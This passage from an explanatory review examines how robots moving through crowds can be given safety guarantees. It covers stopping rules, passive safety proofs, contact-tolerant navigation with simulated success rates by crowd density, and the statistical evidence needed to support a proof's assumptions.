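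The stopping rule has a similar effect. If the robot's radius is 20 centimetres and the average person's is 40, a gap of 1.5 metres requires a circle of about 14 square metres around the robot with nobody's centre inside it. If 20 people stand at random in CrowdNav++'s 144 square metres, that circle is empty only about 15% of the time. At one person per square metre, it is empty about one time in a million. A robot can slow down instead of stopping, but even at its slowest it needs a gap of 30 centimetres, because a person can walk that far before it reacts.

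One response is to weaken the guarantee. Passive safety does not require preventing every collision, and passive orientation safety excludes people outside the robot's view. Better-shaped error bands also help. People's movements are often hardest to predict in one direction, and a circular band must widen in all directions to allow for that. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* replaces the circles with ellipses, which covered more of the true positions with 60% less area.

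A robot that never moves would satisfy any rule against hitting people, so Mitsch and colleagues also proved that a safe robot can make progress. For example, they proved that it can get past an intersection with a moving obstacle. The proof shows that a successful sequence of decisions exists, but not that the robot will choose it. The proof also assumes that the obstacle never drops below a minimum speed, because otherwise the obstacle could block the way forever. A person who stops to look at the robot would break that assumption.

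Other researchers reply that people normally make way, so a planner should expect them to. Cooperation models predict the robot's and people's movements together, which frees the robot from many apparent dead ends. But the risk then falls on people who do not make way, as happened with the policy that Santjoko and colleagues trained among people who did. According to Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, planners that model interaction this way perform better in practice but have no safety guarantees.

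Morgenstein, Jiao and Sentis (2023), in *Learning Contact-based Navigation in Crowds*, argue that a robot in a packed station should plan for gentle contact. They point out that tripping over a robot that has frozen in place may hurt people more than the contact it avoided. They trained a policy to follow a route while keeping contact forces low compared with 130 newtons, the average pain threshold for the lower leg in an industrial standard. They ran 360 simulated trials and counted a trial as successful if no contact exceeded that force.

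| People per square metre | Trials within the force limit |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | 96% |
| 1 | 90% |
| Above 1 (up to 1.6) | 73% |

These rates come from sampling, so they are not guarantees, and even the best is far too low for a hospital. Because 130 newtons is an average, some people will feel pain at lower forces. The failures also came from the weak points of the other methods. The camera could not see feet and lower legs closer than 25 centimetres, and sometimes the robot recognized a person but could not stop in time. The controller on Paez-Granados and colleagues' wheelchair limits the contact force, but it assumes the robot is touching someone at only one point and that there is free space to slide into.

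### Evidence for the assumptions

With a safety proof, a tester can count failures of the proof's assumptions instead of collisions. Suppose a robot is proven passively safe, meaning that it won't hit anyone while it is moving, as long as nobody moves faster than 3 metres per second, its sensors detect everyone within 2.55 metres, and its brakes work as specified. It can then hit someone while moving only if at least one of these assumptions fails during the trip. The probability of such a collision is therefore at most the sum of the three failure probabilities, even if the failures tend to happen together.

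To keep that sum below 1 in 10,000 trips, each assumption can fail on at most 1 trip in 30,000. Supporting all three limits with 95% confidence requires checking each assumption over about 123,000 trips without finding a failure. That is more than the 30,000 collision-free trips that would support the overall limit directly, so the proof has not reduced the evidence required.

The evidence is much easier and safer to collect, though. Engineers can test brakes repeatedly on an empty track, and an operator can measure how fast people move in a corridor before any robot arrives. Mitsch and colleagues also convert their proofs into monitors that run on the real robot and check whether its situation still matches the model. A monitor could slow the robot down when someone runs, but it could not respond to a person the sensors had missed. The assumption that the sensors detect people is therefore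 likely to be the hardest to support.

Simulation can help find mistakes. If a passively safe robot hits someone while moving in a simulator where all the proof's assumptions hold, the software doesn't match the proof. Engineers can also make simulated brakes fade or sensors fail to see how bad the consequences would be. But a simulator can't show how often the assumptions fail in a real building, because its designers chose how fast people walk, how well the sensors work and how hard the robot brakes.
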